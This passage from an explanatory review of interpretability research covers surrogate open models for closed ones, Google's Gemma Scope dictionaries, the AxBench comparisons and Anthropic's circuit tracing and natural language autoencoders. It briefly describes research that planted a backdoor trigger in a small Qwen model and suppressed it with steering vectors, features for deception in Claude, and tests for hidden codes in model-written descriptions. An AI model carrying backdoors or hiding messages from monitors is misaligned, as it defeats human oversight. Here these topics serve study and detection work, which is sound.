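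The team could compare mechanisms only among the five open models. Their attention fell on the same parts of the prompt, with a median $r^2$ of .904 for average attention. But one model's attention explained only .002 of the variation in another's attributions, or about .20 when the team ignored the direction of each effect. Matching attention patterns therefore don't show that the same parts of the prompt drive both models' answers. Deleting sentences from the prompt through an API gives better evidence of whether they do.

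However, attention is a poor proxy for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The team left comparisons of sparse autoencoder features, steering vectors and circuits across models to future work. The study also covers only questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas people mostly use language models to write open-ended text.

### When a surrogate works

Agreement between the models varied widely around these averages, depending on the question. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third of questions, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match GPT-4o 63% of the time, and a random choice 29%. In the other two-thirds, Qwen matched GPT-4o only 47% of the time.

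An outsider can compute this ranking without GPT-4o and use it to decide when to trust the surrogate. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help with that decision. The method worked much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones, because a passage often states a true answer in one sentence. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage never mentions, which leaves no sentence to delete.

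The results for errors are worse. When a closed model got a question wrong, it shared a top sentence with Qwen on 66–80% of the top-third questions where Qwen made the same mistake, depending on the closed model, and on 40–49% of those Qwen got right. So a surrogate explains a closed model's mistakes badly unless it makes them too. This is a serious limitation for safety research, much of which is about failures.

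*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Explanations from small, cheap models reached over 90% fidelity to expensive ones at 9.5% of the cost, but the method first runs a statistical check that the two models behave alike around the inputs in question. The studies measure fidelity differently, so the 90% isn't comparable with an $r^2$ of .451. Both results can be true if surrogates work well in cases that someone has checked but are unreliable elsewhere.

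### Whether different networks learn the same things

The main theoretical argument for surrogates is the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. Weak universality would be enough for a surrogate to suggest how a closed model probably solves a problem, but moving a particular feature or steering vector between models requires something closer to the strong version.

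The most precise evidence comes from tiny networks. In one study of modular addition (clock arithmetic), different small networks learned apparently unrelated circuits, which seemed to refute universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this with equations showing that all the architectures it covers represent the numbers with the same class of geometric shapes.

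Results from slightly larger models also support a limited form of the hypothesis. *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites research in which some neurons recurred across separate training runs of GPT-2. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) covers models from a two-layer transformer to the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70m. Two copies of a model trained from different random starting points learned the same features, but the features pointed in different directions. Rotating one copy's activation space made them match. This is a problem for anyone studying a closed model, because finding the right rotation requires activations from both models.

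Sparse autoencoders make it even harder to compare an open model with a closed one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data and changed only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. If two dictionaries for one model differ this much, a mismatch between the dictionaries of two models may not mean that the models differ. Researchers also can't treat any single dictionary as the definitive list of what a model represents.

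A more ambitious claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the evidence for it. First, some common similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated models, by an amount that grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a model's activations (its width) and $n$ is the number of inputs compared. Wider models therefore look more alike by chance. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

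To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded, recalculated the scores many times and used the results as a baseline. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. But inputs that were neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in the other, although the distances between them did not match. The overlap expected by chance between an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, so with 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs it is 1%, whatever the size of the models. This convergence is real, but a researcher would need much more to transfer a feature from one model to another without adjustment.

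None of these experiments examined the internals of a closed frontier model, and researchers who have surveyed the field are cautious about extrapolating to such models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or task. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that frontier models differ so much in training data and design that each needs its own analysis.

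### A proposal to release small "analog" models

Researchers might get a better surrogate if the closed model's developer made one. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release an analog. The analog would be a small open model trained on the same data and then distilled from the frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it.

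The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the frontier model, so a trillion-parameter model would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion. The company would publish the analog under a permissive licence within one to three months of releasing the frontier model. The release would include the analog's weights, a description of its architecture, a general account of its training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. Outsiders could then develop interpretability tools and safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the frontier model.

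All four authors work at Martian, an AI company. They list smaller companies and start-ups among those who would benefit from the law, so their employer plausibly has an interest in it. This is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though not to dismiss the proposal.

The proposal's best evidence is that steering vectors can move between models. In a study led by Narmeen Oozeer, one of the proposal's four authors, researchers gave a small Qwen model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They found a steering vector that suppressed the misbehaviour and used a small network to translate it for two other models, including a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The trigger had worked almost every time, but after the intervention it worked less than 5% of the time. A separate team moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one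 with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

The largest jump in model size in these experiments is eightfold, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. The translation step also requires internal data from the receiving model, which only the company has. Under the law, outsiders could invent methods but would depend on the company to find out whether those methods worked on the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

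Distillation may also change the mechanisms that researchers want to study. A student model learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs, but two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons, as the invented shop emails show. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) finds that distillation restructures the student's internal circuits relative to the teacher's, although it focuses on a pair of small models. A possible remedy is to train the student to match relevant parts of the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs, which *Circuit Distillation* (2025) reports can transfer mechanisms. But a company must first work out which of the teacher's circuits matter, and the proposed law doesn't require that.

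Data from Chlenski and colleagues suggest that using an open model from the same family as the closed one helps slightly. On BoolQ, the median agreement on attributions between Llama 3.1 8B and the three larger Llama models was .450, compared with .393 for pairs of open and closed models from different families. The same-family figure comes from only three pairs. An analog distilled directly from its frontier model might do better, but this needs testing before a law relies on it.

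Companies would probably object more to the loss of trade secrets. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that the range of permitted sizes hides the scale and architecture of the frontier model. It hides the scale only partly, since an analog with 8 billion parameters would reveal that the large model has between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion. Nor does it hide the architecture well, because the law would require the company to give the analog an identical or closely matching type of architecture and to document it. Upadhyay and colleagues also compare analogs to generic drugs, but generic drugs compete with the original after its patents expire, whereas an analog would come out three months after the frontier model's launch.

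Cost is a weaker objection. The proposal estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This may be too low, because the estimate follows the procedure for JetMoE, which its developers trained for about $100,000. An analog would have to train on the same data as a frontier model, which could take far more computing. Even at ten times the estimate, though, an analog would cost only about 1% of the frontier budget that the proposal assumes.

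### What scientists can conclude about a closed model

Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should use open-weight models where they can to avoid this difficulty. They reject the common excuse that only closed models have state-of-the-art abilities, because outsiders can't properly verify the comparison behind it. They also think reviewers should be willing to reject papers that draw unsupported conclusions from closed models.

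They allow three exceptions. A single success by a closed model proves that some system can do a task, even if nobody can repeat it. A mathematical proof from a closed model is as useful as any other, since people can check it. Researchers who study how AI products affect the public have good reason to use those products. None of these exceptions covers claims about a closed model's mechanisms.

Even with a surrogate, the claim is still about the closed model, which its owner can change at any time. Chlenski and colleagues repeated the BoolQ experiment about two months after the original run. The open models reproduced their earlier results exactly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeats, but its attributions had a correlation of only .925 with those from the original run, and the team concluded that the service had changed in the meantime. A surrogate that passes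 a test may therefore need to be tested again within a few months.

The public code lets anyone repeat the comparison between open models, but outsiders can't extend the mechanistic part to GPT-4o or Gemini. OpenAI and Google could, since they have their own models' weights and can download Qwen. The sentence-level experiments on four open models took two to four hours per question set on a single GPU. A frontier model would need more hardware, but its developer already runs it for customers. If a developer hasn't checked how well open models stand in for its own, lack of access can't be the reason, and cost probably isn't either.

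## Gemma Scope, the dictionaries Google DeepMind gave away

Even with a model's weights, someone must train sparse autoencoders to produce a dictionary of its features, and a full set costs far more than most university laboratories can spend. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has twice paid for such a set and given it away. Both sets are for Gemma, Google's family of small open-weight models, not for Gemini, the closed family behind Google's main AI products.

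### The two releases

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first set, which covers Gemma 2. The researchers trained autoencoders at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and at three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. In each layer of the two smaller models, they covered three sites: the output of the attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP sublayer; and the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

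The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, although many of the features probably overlap. The team also trained versions that allow more or fewer features to be active at once, which brings the number of autoencoders to over 2,000. The licence lets anyone use, change and republish them.

The second set came out in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, added transcoders at every layer, so that outsiders could trace computations as well as list features. Some of them have an extra term:

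$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ handles the linear part of the sublayer's computation, and the features account for the rest. The release also includes tools that cover several layers at once, such as cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.

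| | Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in full | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3 with 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Transcoders | The 2-billion model only | Every model and layer |
| Cross-layer transcoders | None | The 270-million and 1-billion models |
| Features per autoencoder | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
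| Tools for chat-tuned models | Three layers of the 9-billion model | Every model |
| Data stored during training | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The last two figures for the newer set come from Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which describes the set as, to the team's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

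### What a full set costs

To train an autoencoder, researchers run the model on billions of tokens and collect the activations. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and its residual stream holds 3,584 numbers for each token. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes, so recording the residual stream at every layer takes

$$42 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.6 \text{ MB per token}$$

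Google DeepMind trained the smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, which comes to 2.4 petabytes of activations for one site per layer. It trained most of the others on 8 billion tokens, which doubles that figure, and each layer has three sites. Storing each number in two bytes would halve the total, but that would still be far too much for an ordinary university cluster.

The team saved activations to disk because they wanted to train many autoencoders on the same ones. They estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them. The disks had to be fast, since training a single autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

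The first set of dictionaries took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced the release, puts the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That comparison leaves out the compute used to run the larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.

Most of the expense comes from covering the whole model. When training a dictionary of about 131,000 features, eight of Google's fairly old TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. A good academic group could afford one such run, but not hundreds. Lieberum and colleagues consider full coverage essential for ambitious circuit analysis, because following a computation through the model requires a dictionary at each step.

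Cost also limited what Google released. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate block of decoder weights for every pair of layers it connects. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so it needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 blocks. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and would need 1,953 blocks, each larger because the model's activations are wider. Google trained these transcoders only for its two smallest models. Outsiders studying a larger Gemma model would have to pay to train their own or use single-layer transcoders instead. In McDougall and colleagues' test on Gemma 3 1B, single-layer transcoders needed more features to account for the same share of the model's output.

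### The choices that come with a free dictionary

People who use a free dictionary accept its maker's choice of model, layers, dictionary size and training text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led test of ways to control language models, reports choosing Gemma 2 2B and 9B because they already had trained dictionaries, which saved money. It left out the 27-billion-parameter model because nobody had published a list of what that model's features stood for.

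Free software makes the same models even easier to study. TransformerLens loads an open-weight model and lets researchers read and change its activations. SAELens lets them train sparse autoencoders or load ones already trained. An autoencoder only numbers its features, so somebody has to work out what each one responds to. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing features, does this at scale by having a language model read passages on which a feature is active and write a short label.

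Google paid for the training but relied on outsiders for some of the work that made the results easy to use. Both technical papers credit Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges with helping on Neuronpedia's interactive demos, pages about individual features, and teaching materials. Google's announcements describe the demos as "courtesy of Neuronpedia".

Labels influence which dictionaries people study. Wu and colleagues took the concepts for their benchmark from Neuronpedia's labels, so they tested dictionaries that had already been labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that these were versions with relatively many features active at once. Google had also released sparser versions, which some evidence suggested were better for steering, but they had no labels.

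Researchers who use Gemma Scope also inherit Google's choice of training text. Google used text from the same distribution as the training data for the first Gemma models, and it hasn't published that data. Jørgensen and Hansen worked with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and could only guess whether Google's text included any. Google's text was also mostly English. Of the datasets Google tested, the autoencoders did worst on the multilingual Europarl dataset, so someone studying how Gemma handles several languages starts with a weaker tool.

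Every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same random seed, which determines the initial weights. This may have misled another research group, which found that features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched up well. Paulo and Belrose, who learned about the shared seed from DeepMind's interpretability team in private correspondence, think it probably contributed to this result. Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoders with different seeds, so researchers can check for such effects.

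Google also suggested uses for the tools. The *Gemma Scope* paper ends with a list of open problems by Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability work. The problems include what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition and how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. The 2025 list focuses more on hidden goals, deceptive planning and unfaithful reasoning. McDougall and colleagues add that they are now "less excited" about researching new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

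The influence of these lists is hard to judge. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces Gemma Scope 2 as background and studies a topic on the list, but researchers were already studying fine-tuning before Google listed it. In its 2025 announcement, Google says the first release enabled research on hallucinations, information that models withhold, and safer training. Without a count of papers, these examples don't show how far the release shifted the field. The clearest evidence is still the Stanford team's explanation that they used Gemma because the expensive part was free.

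### AxBench and the simple baselines

In his 2024 list, Nanda also invited researchers to challenge the method by testing whether sparse autoencoders find a model's "true" concepts and whether they beat fair baselines on practical tasks. AxBench compared them with baselines at two layers of each of the two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer.

In the first task, detection, a method had to recognise whether a passage contained a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the team used 72 passages that contained it and 72 that did not. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the passages containing the concept for less than a cent per concept. The test passages included traps in which a related word had a different meaning.

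One of the simplest competitors is called difference in means. It averages the model's activations over the passages with the concept and subtracts the average over those without it:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations. The direction $w$ plays the same role as an autoencoder feature. A passage whose activations point along $w$ probably contains the concept.

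The second task was steering. The team gave Gemma ordinary instructions and tried to make it bring the concept into its replies. For difference in means and for autoencoders, this meant adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations. A language model then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($r$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

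$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/r}$$

The score is 0 if any of the ratings is 0, so a fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0.

The table gives average scores for some of the methods. For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a passage that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
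|---|---|---|
| Asking in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the example passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
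| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Google's costly autoencoders were worse at detection than an average over 144 passages, and even their best-chosen features did only slightly better than a program that counts words. Prompting was by far the best method for steering, although it needs no access to the model's internals and so also works on closed models.

In AxBench, choosing features with the example passages instead of the labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Better selection did not improve steering. AxBench doesn't measure whether an autoencoder finds concepts that nobody thought to name, which is the main reason to train one.

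Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, published a partial rebuttal. They used different autoencoders from the same release, very sparse ones for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Sparsity seemed to make little difference to their results. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and measured how often each feature was active in each post. They matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball", filtered out features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

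Both results can be right. AxBench sampled from the labelled features, while the Danish study picked the most promising ones, so AxBench is better evidence about a typical feature and the Danish study about a good one. For outside scrutiny, it matters more that two university groups with no special access were able to test Google's dictionaries, disagree about them in public and release their code.

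### Whether two dictionaries agree

Nanda's question about "true" concepts is harder to test, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose tested an easier prediction, that if such a list exists and autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same model and data should find the same features. For Llama 3 8B, they found that most features did not recur with a different random seed.

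Their method first pairs the features of the two dictionaries, since feature 12 in one has no particular relation to feature 12 in the other. An algorithm gives each feature exactly one partner, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. It does this once with the encoder vectors, which detect a feature, and once with the decoder vectors, which write it back. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

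On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model than Llama, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. When the team trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature it was paired with responded to stray characters inside longer words.

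An auditor who hopes to certify a model as safe may search its dictionary for a feature related to deception and find none, even though a dictionary trained with a different random seed might have contained one.

These percentages come from autoencoders trained for the study, so they don't apply directly to Google's. Agreement was higher for an older type of autoencoder than for the newer TopK type. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

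Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect of the amount of training data, which also bears on cost. They trained autoencoders on three models, including Gemma 2 2B, and compared those trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They streamed text through the model and trained on the activations as it produced them, which avoids storing petabytes of data.

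The small versions reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but many of their features were different. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched features in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. A university group might therefore be able to train a dictionary that performs well on standard tests for much less than Google spent, but it probably wouldn't find the same features.

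More data may not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually converge under certain conditions, including that a single best set of features exists. The results on random seeds give some reason to doubt that condition. But Ghosh and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and that different dictionaries cover similar regions of activation space. If so, the dictionaries may differ mostly in how they divide the same information.

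### Why Gemma has public dictionaries and Gemini does not

OpenAI made a different choice in June 2024, a few weeks before the first Gemma Scope. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes training the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI released the code, a tool for viewing features, and autoencoders for open-source models. Outsiders can use these to test the method, but they can't rerun the GPT-4 experiment.

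Publishing the GPT-4 autoencoder would have been of limited use to outsiders, who have no GPT-4 activations to run through it. It would also have revealed a trade secret, because the size of the encoder matrix shows how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Google didn't have this second problem with Gemma, whose dimensions were already public.

Most other public work on dictionaries also uses models with open weights. *Llama Scope* (2024), which Jørgensen and Hansen cite, extracted millions of features from Llama 3.1 8B. A team mostly from Alibaba has trained autoencoders on the company's Qwen3 models, and the start-up Goodfire has released some for open models. A company that has already published a model's weights gives up very little by publishing a dictionary for it.

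Google gains something in return. In its 2024 announcement, it said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". That attracts researchers to Google's models instead of Meta's or Alibaba's. Google also gets free research on models built with the same technology as Gemini. If a method works on Gemma, only Google can try it on Gemini.

Still, it would be unfair to call the releases marketing. If Google had only wanted good publicity, it could have released a demo and kept the autoencoders private. Instead, it asked outsiders to look for flaws, under a licence that did not hinder those who found them. DeepMind's own interpretability team later published negative results about sparse autoencoders.

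Google has not released dictionaries for Gemini, and this shows more clearly where commercial interest sets the limit. Google has Gemini's weights, a working method and enough money to store 110 petabytes of activations for a research project, so neither access nor cost explains the omission. The reason is probably secrecy, though an outsider can't tell how much of that is due to competition and how much to security. Google could reduce the problem without publishing any part of Gemini by reporting which of the features and circuits that outsiders find in Gemma 3 27B also appear in its closed models.

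## Anthropic's studies of Claude, with closed weights and open tools

Anthropic has no open-weight family like Gemma, so its interpretability researchers mostly study Claude, the model the company sells. Since 2024 they have published four major studies of Claude's internals, which are among the most detailed public accounts of how a commercial language model works. Nobody outside the company can rerun the main experiments on the same models.

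The earliest, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, all from one layer near the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in other languages and in photographs. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. They also found features for flattery, deception and bugs in code.

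Anthropic published a browser of the features, and for about a day it let the public chat with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. It did not release the autoencoders or Claude's weights, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* had to use Llama.

### How researchers make an attribution graph

In 2025, Anthropic moved from studying the concepts Claude represents to studying the steps by which it chooses the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a four-stage method for drawing these steps, one prompt at a time, in a diagram called an attribution graph. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

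1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, of the kind that Google later released for its smallest Gemma 3 models. Its estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is
$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$
where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They remove the model's MLP sublayers and put the transcoder in their place, which gives a "replacement model" built from features. It is an imperfect copy. For a small 18-layer test model, the best version picked the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. (The team had left out prompts that the original got wrong or found easy.) To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and a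 scaling step. The output then matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each feature $s$ contributed to each later feature $t$, much as Dunefsky and colleagues did, by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight of the connection:
$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$
All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
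4. They return to the real model, strengthen or weaken a feature's direction in its activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers. A "Texas" feature with a strength of 4 connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0. A "Dallas" feature with a strength of 6 connects to the same feature with a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 0.6. About three-quarters of the total input of 2.6 comes through the "Texas" feature. The graph suggests that the model mostly identified the state and then its capital, with some help from a direct association between Dallas and Austin. If so, suppressing the "Texas" feature should make "Austin" much less likely.

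The last step is necessary because a replacement model can produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found that their interventions generally had effects in the direction shown in the graphs, with some deviations.

Freezing attention also means that a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In one of the team's examples, the prompt gives the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the first letter of its acronym, "N", and the model adds "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their initial letters, to "DAG", but "National" has hardly any influence. The team suspects that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

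*On the Biology* describes ten investigations of this kind. In the best known, Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" are active at the end of that line, before the model starts the next one, and the model uses them to plan the rhyme. Other cases cover multi-step reasoning and how the model avoids inventing facts.

The researchers got satisfying insight from only about 25% of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are successes picked from a larger set. They are good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans ahead, but weak evidence of how often it does.

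### What outsiders found with circuit-tracer

Two months after the papers came out, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that makes attribution graphs for open-weight models. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the project with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *Circuit-Tracer* that researchers previously had to combine several complicated libraries to find, view and test a circuit.

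The library is easy to try. Its PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a tutorial that repeats findings from *On the Biology* on an open model and runs on free cloud GPUs. The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B came from Google's Gemma Scope, so outsiders could test a method invented on Claude partly because a competitor had paid for the transcoders.

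Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, jointly reviewed what happened next. EleutherAI wrote its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire built another version for internal use. People had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the review. The groups reproduced many of the original findings on small models:

- On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. It also used shortcuts that went straight from Dallas to Austin.
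- Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark where a clause ends. It uses them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", in which "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Researchers altered these features and the model continued the sentence differently.
- Goodfire gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and traced how it predicts a number above 11. Some features favoured larger numbers only when the first year was close to 11, while others did so regardless of the year. One favoured even numbers after odd ones, which is no help with this task.

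This is good evidence that the method works on more than one company's models. The inventors of the method helped write the review, so it isn't fully independent, but the tools and models are public and anyone can repeat the examples. The reviewers concede that the mechanisms found in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. That may be because small models do less interesting things, but outsiders can't test this explanation on Haiku.

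Work on open models has also cast doubt on one kind of finding about Claude. Earlier research suggested that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that act like entries in a look-up table, each for a particular combination of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues think that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into such pieces, because training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its shape. The look-up features that *On the Biology* reports for addition in Haiku may be part of how Haiku adds or partly an effect of the transcoder, and only Anthropic can run the experiments to find out.

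The reviewers also point out that an attribution graph shows how a model did one calculation, such as adding 57 and 39, so researchers need many graphs to work out the model's general method for addition. They say that in many graphs, the error terms from step 2 carry so much of the influence that nobody can follow the circuit.

### Natural language autoencoders

Even a pruned attribution graph can contain hundreds of nodes, and reading one takes training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that outputs ordinary text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

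A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ from the original model in a slot in its prompt where a word would normally go. It writes a description $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training reduces the average rebuilding error:

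$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild the activation. The reconstructor learns by direct correction, since the original activation is known. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The idea is that if another network can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of what was in the activation.

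The team scores an NLA on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Its NLAs reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, and in some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize text passages by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and first trained both copies on those summaries. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases, because the NLA starts out imitating one model's guesses about another's thoughts.

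The researchers also checked whether the verbaliser's descriptions contained a hidden code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the points in them or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The verbaliser's descriptions are often wrong in their details. For the carrot couplet, one description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. People can catch these errors by reading the prompt, but they can't check a description of the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might also infer something from the activation that the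 original model never computed.

The most persuasive example involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt gave any obvious hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated a prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The NLA had led them to a prediction they could check without it, but an outsider could not have made the same check because the training data, like the weights, is private.

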